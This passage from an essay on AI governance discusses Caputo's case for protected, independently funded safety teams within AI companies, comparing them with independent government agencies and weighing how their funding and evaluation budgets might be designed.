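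Caputo accepts that protected teams would slow executives down, use resources that could have gone into beneficial products, and make it harder to remove incompetent or obstructive people. Critics of independent agencies make the same complaint, and American law has moved towards giving presidents more control over those agencies since the Supreme Court's decision in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Caputo replies that the case for independence is stronger in a company, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company's profits can conflict with the public good.

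The separate fund needs the most careful design. Caputo wants it to be independent of the company's continued growth, so that safety staff do not fear for their jobs when they oppose a profitable release. But a fixed sum would soon become too small, as OpenAI's promise of computing power did. A fund that rose with revenue would keep pace, but it would give the staff a stake in the growth they are supposed to check. It might be better to guarantee a set number of evaluation days and amount of computing power for each new model, with more for larger models. The team's budget would then grow with its workload, and the team would lose nothing by delaying a release.
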